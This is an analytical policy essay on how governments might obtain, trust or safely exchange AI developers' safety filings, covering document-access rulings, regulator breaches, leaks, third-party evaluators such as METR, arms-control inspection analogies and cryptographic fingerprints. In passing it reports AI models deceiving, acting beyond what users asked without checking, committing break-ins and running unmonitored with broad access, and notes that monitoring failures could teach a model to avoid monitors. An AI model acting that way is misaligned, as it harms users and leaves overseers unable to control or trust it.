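The closest precedent for an AI safety filing concerns the social media platform X. In September 2023 a journalist asked the European Commission for X's first annual report on risks such as illegal content, which EU law requires the largest platforms to write. The Commission refused, and later argued that it could presume such reports confidential without examining X's. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) called this maladministration and said the Commission should have assessed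 this particular report. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot overrule the Commission. More than two and a half years after the request, the journalist had only the redacted version that X had published.

The Ombudsman relied heavily on the platforms' legal duty to publish these reports. That argument would be weaker for a model report, because AI developers that sign the Code of Practice need to publish only summaries, and only in some cases. Another decision by the European Ombudsman, *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with a request* (March 2026), is probably a better guide. In that case, the Ombudsman accepted the Commission's refusal to release a company's application for a mining project because it contained business strategy, expertise and project plans throughout. Much of a model report would fit that description too.

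A request for part of an incident report might have a better chance of succeeding, since the public has an obvious interest in knowing how a model caused harm. In the X case, the Ombudsman wrote that the fast pace of AI development added to the public interest in timely information about platforms' risks.

The Commission has also made it easier to refuse requests for documents. Its 2024 rules presume that disclosure would be harmful when a document belongs to a case under the EU's digital platform laws or "comparable administrative procedures", a phrase that could cover investigations under the AI Act. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* objects that no EU court had endorsed this presumption for platform cases when the Commission adopted it. Commission officials told the European Ombudsman that the rules were being challenged in the General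 Court.

The European Commission has released some documents about AI on request. In 2023 a non-governmental organisation asked for papers on the proposed AI Act from the Commission's trade department. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission released three of the 14 documents in full and seven with personal data removed. It withheld parts of two others and refused to release the remaining two. These papers were about making the law, so they were much less likely than a safety filing to contain a developer's secrets.

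Foreigners can file freedom of information requests with US federal agencies, but the law bars intelligence agencies such as the NSA from releasing records to foreign governments. California exempts safety filings from its public records law, so requesters can't use that law to get the filings themselves. China's rules on disclosing government information exclude state secrets and usually trade secrets.

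### Parliaments, courts and whistleblowers

Parliaments can demand more than an ordinary applicant can. The US Congress can subpoena companies and federal agencies, and the Constitution protects members from being prosecuted or sued for what they say in debate. Foreign governments can read whatever a congressional inquiry publishes, though they cannot start one. The European Parliament has weaker powers over companies. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and ENISA about Mythos's cyber risks, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

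A parliament can occasionally get a foreign company's documents. In November 2018, a committee of Britain's House of Commons learned that an American businessman visiting London was carrying internal Facebook documents. His company had obtained them through a lawsuit in California, where a judge had sealed them. The committee compelled him to hand them over and published about 250 pages the following month. A committee investigating an AI accident could try something similar, though companies have presumably become more careful about who travels with such files.

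The documents had left Facebook through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Judges usually order the parties to keep trade secrets confidential. A foreign government can also ask a US federal court to make someone in the court's district produce evidence for a case abroad. Ecuador used this procedure to seek evidence from experts who had worked for the oil company Chevron. If a model disrupted a Brazilian hospital, Brazil could sue the developer at home and then ask an American judge for its incident records. The judge could refuse the request or restrict how Brazil used the records. If the judge agreed, Brazil would have the company's original records and would not need the regulator's copy.

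European courts also allow some access to secret material. Gauci discusses a 2025 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company could not use trade secrecy as a blanket reason not to explain an automated decision. A court or authority must weigh the company's interest against the affected person's. In another case, RegioJet, the court recognised that national judges may restrict who sees sensitive evidence. Someone harmed by a model could use these rulings to argue for access to part of the evidence, but neither gives an uninvolved government the right to read a model report.

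Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to authorities at home. EU law protects employees who report a breach of the AI Act to the company or a competent authority. In some circumstances it also protects employees who go public, for instance after the authorities have failed to act. An employee who took a filing to a foreign embassy would not have this protection and might be committing a crime. A foreign government is therefore more likely to learn what a lawful whistleblower knows by reading the news than by hearing from the whistleblower directly.

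### Two break-ins at American regulators

Two intrusions give some idea of what could happen to AI filings. In 2016 someone broke into EDGAR, the system companies use to file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2024 someone broke into a system run by the cybersecurity agency CISA that held security assessments of American chemical plants.

| | SEC, 2016 | CISA, 2024 |
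|---|---|---|
| **What the intruder reached** | Test filings, some with unpublished earnings figures | Potentially plants' security assessments and site plans, chemical surveys, staff-vetting records and user accounts |
| **Was it a proven theft?** | Yes | No; CISA found no evidence that data had left the system |
| **When the agency gave notice** | September 2017 | 20 June 2024, about five months later |
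| **What changed** | The SEC fixed the flaw and stopped collecting some personal data | CISA took the affected system offline and notified participants |

The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the information, according to the statement quoted in Bracewell's *Cyberattacked*. One of the agency's commissioners heard of the intrusion only shortly before the public did, ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Clayton Reveals Cyber Breach in EDGAR* (2017) reported. Investigators then found that a test filing had also exposed the names, birth dates and social security numbers of two people, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *SEC Chairman Comments on Cyber Intrusion Review*. In January 2019 the SEC's chairman, Clayton (2019), announced charges against several alleged participants in the scheme. The SEC alleged in its complaint that the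 scheme made at least $4.1 million in illegal profits.

The chemical files resemble AI safety filings more closely, because they describe both a danger and the measures against it. CISA (2024) warned companies that an intruder might have reached these files over four days in January. CISA had encrypted the files, which may have prevented a serious loss. But Congress had let the law behind the programme expire the previous July, so CISA could no longer enforce the programme but still held companies' sensitive plans. The AI Act requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, which should reduce this risk in Europe if officials comply.

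It is unclear whether anyone has stolen AI filings from a regulator. The EDGAR thieves needed to trade on what they took, and their trades left a trail. An intelligence service could read a stolen model report without visibly acting on it, so the theft might stay hidden much longer than the one at the SEC did.

### Leaks to the press

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, and the company confirmed this the same day. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

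It is hard to tell how much of this was a leak. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says Jain spoke to the Journal herself. OpenAI may have planned the disclosure, or it may have agreed to talk because the newspaper already had the story.

Either way, the press coverage gave foreign governments information that might not have been in any regulator's files. Under the EU's Code and California's law, the main reports on a model are due only around its release, so a developer that shelves the model before then may never have to write them. But the coverage did not include the test results, so foreign governments could not judge how deceptive the model was or whether OpenAI's standard was strict.

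Regulators also leak documents. In February 2026 the news service MLex saw an internal European Commission note on which AI Act rules to prioritise, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Leaking a note about the Commission's own plans is less risky for an official than leaking a company's test results.

Company secrets seem to leak more often from companies than from government, probably because more people at the companies know them. Hundreds of engineers may hear that a launch has been called off, while the AI Office's model evaluation unit is small. Employees may leak because they are worried about safety or angry with their managers, and executives sometimes want a story to appear on their own terms. Officials have less to gain from leaking a company's secrets, and in the United States they can go to prison for it. This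 comparison may somewhat overstate the difference, since journalists write far more about OpenAI than about the AI Office.

### How far to trust a leaked file

A leaked filing is more credible than a press release in one respect, because the company wrote it for an authority that can fine it for misleading answers. But the company also wanted to impress that authority. An internal email between two worried engineers might be more candid, although they might not know what the rest of the company had found.

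A leaker also chooses what to pass on. If a foreign ministry received only the page reporting that a model completed 80% of a set of biological tasks, it would not know how hard the tasks were, how human experts had scored or whether the testers had switched off the safeguards. A leaker who wanted to cause alarm would leave out the pages containing those details.

A stolen filing might also have been planted to mislead whoever took it. In the early 1980s French intelligence gave the CIA details of the Western technology that Soviet spies were trying to obtain, and the CIA arranged for the spies to receive flawed designs. A government that suspected a rival of reading its AI filings could do something similar, perhaps exaggerating a model's abilities to frighten the rival or understating them to make the rival complacent.

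To check whether a leaked model report is genuine, a ministry can compare it with the published summary, but a match is weak evidence because a forger can read the summary too. If the report describes a Chinese model with downloadable weights, the ministry can repeat the tests, which provides much better evidence. The developer may also confirm the leak, as OpenAI did in September, but a regulator bound by secrecy usually cannot.

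The ministry may then find the file hard to use. If it quotes a secret test result in negotiations, the other side will know the ministry has the file. A company can make small changes to each copy of a document so that a quoted sentence identifies who leaked it. The file may still help the ministry decide what to test or which of its own systems to protect.

### How fear of leaks affects what companies file

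In the X case, the European Commission argued that releasing a risk report could invite legal challenges and undermine the purpose of the reporting and its dialogue with the platform. But the European Ombudsman thought disclosure was unlikely to damage trust, because the largest platforms must cooperate and the Commission can fine them if they don't.

The Ombudsman's argument is convincing for information the law clearly requires, but less so for anything a company can choose to leave out, such as an engineer's doubts about a test or an early warning about an incident that may not be reportable. A company worried about leaks could obey the law with a short, dry report and discuss the rest by telephone. The AI Office can demand more information, but only if it knows what to ask for.

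The European Commission's procedural regulation may add to this caution. Anyone who volunteers a document for formal proceedings against a developer agrees in advance that the developer's outside advisers may get access to it. A company with evidence about an incident involving a competitor's model might reasonably wait for a formal demand before handing it over, though the Commission may also grant access to documents it obtains by demand.

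Less frank filings would also hurt foreign governments that receive them lawfully. If a developer omits a near miss from its report to the AI Office for fear of a leak, even a close ally with a confidentiality arrangement will not read about it.

Regulators can limit the damage from a leak by holding less information. A thief would learn little from short summaries, and California's incident reports are already brief. But a regulator that receives only summaries cannot easily tell whether a company tested its model properly.

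Inspection on site avoids some of this problem. The Commission can already require a developer's outside advisers to read sensitive documents at its own premises. Gauci proposes secure facilities, funded by an industry levy, where technical experts would examine AI systems. If the most sensitive records never left such a facility, someone who broke into the regulator's ordinary filing system would not find them. But officials investigating an accident a year later might need records they had seen but not kept.

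Separate storage seems the easiest measure to adopt. A regulator could keep each company's test results, security measures and future plans in different systems, with different staff able to open each. An intruder who reached the test results could learn that a model was dangerous without learning how its developer protected the weights. Staff would need more time to assemble a complete file, which could be a problem when a report concerns an attack in progress.

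## Can disclosure reassure a rival without revealing capabilities?

Disclosure can sometimes reassure a rival, but the most convincing evidence that an AI developer is behaving well often also reveals how capable its models are. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the same problem with weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two states that arm against each other would both save money by agreeing to stop, but few do, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to the difficulty of monitoring. Each side needs to see enough to know that the other is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a war. If no amount of monitoring satisfies one side without endangering the other, both keep arming.

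They found this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In Iraq, monitoring could threaten the government because inspectors searching for weapons might also learn how Saddam Hussein's guards protected him, and the United States wanted him out of power.

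### A simple form of the trade-off

A disclosure works only if it meets two conditions:

- **Chance of exposing a breach ≥ the rival's minimum**
- **Value to the rival ≤ the discloser's maximum**

The minimum chance of detection a rival needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose a state gains *G* from an undetected breach and loses *L* if it is caught. Cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, the minimum is 50%.

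In a hypothetical case, two governments each promise that their developers will not let AI agents do research without monitoring. One government considers three levels of disclosure. The numbers are illustrative, and the last column gives the months of work each disclosure would save the rival.

| Level | Chance of exposing a breach | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Published summary** | 15% | Half a month |
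| **Findings of an outside evaluator** | 55% | 2 months |
| **Full file, with methods and logs** | 90% | 8 months |

If the rival needs at least 50% and the discloser will give away at most three months, only the evaluator's findings meet both conditions. If AI then becomes more valuable and the gain from cheating triples, the rival's minimum rises to 75%, which the evaluator's findings don't meet. The full file would still give away more than three months, so the agreement fails even though neither side has cheated.

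In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If that guess is right, the full file in the example would give away more than the whole American lead.

A state that is behind in AI has its own weakness to hide. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had hidden his lack of weapons of mass destruction partly because he feared Iran. A government whose AI laboratories were weaker than its rivals believed might likewise prefer to keep that hidden.

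### Which facts could a developer safely share?

| Item | What it helps a rival check | What else the rival gains | A less revealing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident counts** | Whether the company finds and admits accidents | Hints about what its models can do | Counts by severity, with the number of records searched |
| **Cyber test results** | Whether the company looks for dangerous skills | A measure of the other side's power to attack | Whether the model crossed an agreed threshold |
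| **Biological test results** | Whether the company looks for weapons knowledge and blocks it | Little, if the rival has its own experts; terrorists could gain more | How often safeguards failed, without the questions |
| **Security measures** | Whether a third party could steal the model | Help for its own thieves | A security level confirmed by outsiders |
| **Training compute** | Whether training stays under an agreed limit | The developer's budget and rough ambitions | Whether the total is above or below the limit |
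| **Internal use** | Whether AI is helping to build AI without supervision | How fast the developer is improving | An outsider's judgement of the monitoring |
| **Risk thresholds** | When the company has promised to act | When the company may stop and let others pass | Full publication |

An incident count means little unless the reader knows how hard the company searched, even though counts look like the easiest item to exchange. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts before announcing in July that its models had committed three break-ins. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, staff discovered a set of transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude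 examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

A foreign government that read only the July announcement would have had an honest but incorrect count of incidents. It would also need to know which incidents the company counts, because the four do not include one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

Rivals may do better to start with disclosures about biological safeguards. Neither the United States nor China would gain from a terrorist making a pathogen, and both have scientists who know more about the subject than a novice with a chatbot. The two countries could compare how often their safeguards fail without exchanging the dangerous questions. Cyber results are harder to share because a rival's intelligence service can use them immediately.

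A coarse grade may be enough to reassure a rival about a company's security measures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a scale from the RAND think tank that runs from SL1 to SL5, where a company at SL5 could resist a leading state's hackers. An evaluator could publish the grade without describing the company's defenses. But a low grade would invite attacks, so a company with poor security would have good reason to refuse publication.

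Training compute can be checked through the physical machines it depends on. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the calculation. Compute is therefore one of the few items on which a rival could get fairly strong evidence while learning little else, although the method cannot find undeclared chips.

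Risk thresholds are easy to publish, but if one company announces that it will pause at a certain level of danger and its rival has made no such promise, the rival knows when it can take the lead. Readers also have to trust the company's account of whether it has crossed the threshold.

### A warning, an advertisement and a threat

The British institute's December report on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models is a warning to hospital security staff to repair their systems. It also shows customers and investors that OpenAI's models are very capable. A foreign defence ministry may take it as a threat, because the models could be used against its own networks.

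The developer can't choose which of these messages a reader takes away. Explaining that its safeguards stop customers from using its models to break into networks should reassure the hospital. It does much less to reassure the ministry, which worries that the developer's own government will get a version without safeguards. Chinese officials had reason to worry about this with Mythos.

Governments may also want a rival to feel threatened, since deterring an attack requires the rival to believe in their capabilities. But to slow a race, they need the rival to believe they will show restraint. If the same agency publishes both kinds of message, the rival will probably prepare for the threat.

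### What METR read that the public could not

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. Ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report runs to 186 pages and that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also admitted that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another admission, about unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also refers to an unreleased "Model 2". A rival government could learn a lot from this document, and much of it is believable because it is unflattering to Anthropic.

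METR also read the internal version and published its assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on that internal report, so it assessed Anthropic's account of its systems without inspecting the systems themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

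Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A model that is unable to cause a catastrophe is fairly safe whatever its aims, but its successor may be able to cause one, so the reassurance may not last.

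The review's most important finding for a foreign government is that the public report was more reassuring about Anthropic's monitoring than the private version. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A description of a monitoring system covers what the company designed it to catch, but a real case can show what it missed or caught too late. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because an example of a monitoring failure could teach someone, or a future model, how to avoid the monitors.

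METR found a second difference between the public and private versions in the section on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, though the gain was already large. In the private version, the company's central estimate was a speedup factor of just under two. It thought the true figure was probably lower, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

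"Less than two" was defensible as a central estimate, but a foreign ministry could reasonably have read it to mean that the models were comfortably below an important threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

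In both cases the public version made the situation look safer than the private one did. Two examples from one company do not establish a rule, and a government should not assume that every redaction hides bad news. But it should treat a developer's public account of its own monitoring as closer to the best case than to the average. These differences came to light only because Anthropic let outsiders read the private version. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for a company that keeps its private version to itself, so a government that trusts Anthropic less because of these findings should trust a more secretive company even less.

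### Can an outsider vouch for the missing evidence?

Readers of a redacted summary can't tell how the missing passages would have affected its conclusion. METR's agreements partly address this by letting it reveal that a company has made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on them. A reader who trusts METR can then learn roughly how much the redactions matter without learning what they contain. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written after METR read the unredacted document, discusses the redactions planned for the public version.

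This kind of attestation had its hardest test in the autumn, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

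METR could publish that conclusion but not most of the support for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is almost exactly Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the facts that would let a rival judge how fast Anthropic was moving could also help the rival move faster.

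Access varies considerably between evaluations. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It ran a few of its own tests over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic has since October given six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic also has no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the headline. The November assessment showed that the right to publish a conclusion is less valuable when the company can remove the evidence for it.

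Some critics think the arrangement is worthless. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and that the two are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated a client's staff would normally have to step aside.

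These criticisms are fair, but they prove less than Gyges claims. METR published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic, something a captured evaluator probably wouldn't have done. The lack of legal authority seems the more serious weakness, because a company could end the arrangement just when the findings became alarming.

China's main objection would be that METR is an American organisation that depends on the goodwill of American companies. A Chinese official has no particular reason to believe its account of evidence he can't see, and an American official would feel the same about a Chinese state laboratory's account of DeepSeek. The two governments could appoint a joint team or each send their own experts, but including the rival's experts would bring back the risk of revealing capabilities, which attestation was supposed to avoid.

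### What arms inspectors may see

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have faced this problem for decades. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may request only the information it needs and must protect industrial secrets. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the state's own premises instead of taking them away. The agency reports to a board that may include the inspected state's rivals. Its restricted reports on Iran regularly reach the press despite its confidentiality rules.

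The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules for inspections that one member demands of another. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances or their traces are present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to offer other evidence that it is complying. No member had demanded such an inspection by 2025, nearly three decades after the convention took effect, so these rules have had little real testing.

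Biological weapons show the risk of relying on disclosure without inspection. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have exchanged yearly declarations about laboratories, outbreaks and related matters, and some make theirs public. In recent years only around half the members have filed. The Soviet Union filed declarations in the late 1980s while running an enormous secret weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a nearly finished draft inspection system, partly because it thought the inspections would put security and business secrets at risk without catching violators.

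The comparison suggests that public declarations alone reassure only those who already trust the author, and that inspection works best when inspectors can count something. The IAEA can account for uranium without learning how to build a bomb. The closest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip, and Scher and colleagues build their proposed US–China agreement around it. States would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

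Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak sensitive information but consider it justified, because they think the alternative carries a serious risk of human extinction. A government that thought the danger smaller would accept much less leakage. Barnett describes a last resort in which a state switches off its chips and lets a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. The inspectors would learn nothing about the models, but the state would lose everything the chips could have earned.

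Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts designed instruments for warhead inspections that measured a secret object inside a container and showed the inspector only whether it passed. A sealed computer could do something similar for AI by running an agreed test on a model and displaying a single answer. Each side would have to satisfy itself that nobody had tampered with the computer. The host could also submit a harmless model for testing and secretly use another, which is a bigger problem than it was with warheads because models are easier to copy and hide.

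### Fingerprints and delayed release

A developer can keep a file secret and later prove that it has not changed the contents. It first runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. The string reveals nothing useful about a long document, but changing a single comma in the document produces a completely different string. If the developer later releases the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and check the result against the published string.

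The contents of a short file can be guessed from its fingerprint. If the secret were only a whole-number test score between 0 and 100, a rival could calculate all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint, and releasing that number with the file.

Fingerprints could also make inspections less intrusive. A company with 1,000 incident records can fingerprint each one, keep combining the fingerprints in pairs until a single string remains, and publish that string. It can later show an inspector one record along with about ten other fingerprints, enough to prove that the record belonged to the original set. The company therefore could not correct its records after learning which ones the inspector wanted. An inspector who chose 20 records at random would see only 2% of the file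 but, if 50 of the 1,000 records were false, would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of them.

But a fingerprint proves only that a file has not changed, and the original may have been false or incomplete. If Anthropic had fingerprinted the results of its July search, it could have proved in September that they were unchanged, but they would still have lacked the fourth incident. A dishonest company could also prepare several versions, publish a fingerprint for each, and later reveal whichever suited it. Regulators could prevent that by allowing one fingerprint per filing, with a fixed deadline. Promising to release a file in two years also does little to reassure a rival now.

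Graded release has a similar weakness. A developer could give the public a summary, trusted governments the test results and inspectors the full record, then move material down a level as it became less sensitive. AI secrets age quickly. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three to sixty each year, so last year's training technique may no longer be worth hiding. But last year's safety evidence has also aged, because it describes models that the company may have stopped using. A rival would normally be on the lowest level, so it would wait longest for the evidence it most wanted.

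### Does publication calm rivals or speed the race?

Supporters of openness argue that secrecy makes rivals assume the worst. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own forces. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviets had only a handful. Earlier access to reliable information might have saved both sides a lot of money.

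In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who helped write METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks that companies can't agree on safety standards, especially international ones, until they know what the others are doing. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to exchange details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from published papers and reports. Publishing the evidence also lets outside scientists judge the evaluators. Readers would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they would not have to accept its interpretation.

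The opposing argument is that if competitors learn from one another's publications, those publications will spread better ways to build models along with better ways to control them. News of progress can also frighten a rival into hurrying, as the launch of Sputnik did in 1957. A Chinese official who saw only the headline that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before would have an obvious reason to ask for more money and chips. Reading further might calm him a little, because METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, and METR considered the possibility that Anthropic's earlier figures had understated its models.

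Sacrifices made for safety do not reliably reassure rivals either, because rivals may interpret them differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic in October with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety. They included delaying Mythos, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China. An American reader might find the whole list reassuring, but Beijing would regard at least the support for export controls and the refusal to sell as hostile.

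Publications about safeguards seem most likely to calm a rival, and those about capabilities most likely to alarm one. If a Chinese laboratory copied Anthropic's way of monitoring its agents, the United States would lose little and would have less reason to fear an accident in China. Cotra says that published reports are seldom detailed enough for another company to copy such methods. Developers could add much of the missing detail without revealing how they train their models, but would still have to withhold the specific gaps in their safeguards that an attacker could use.
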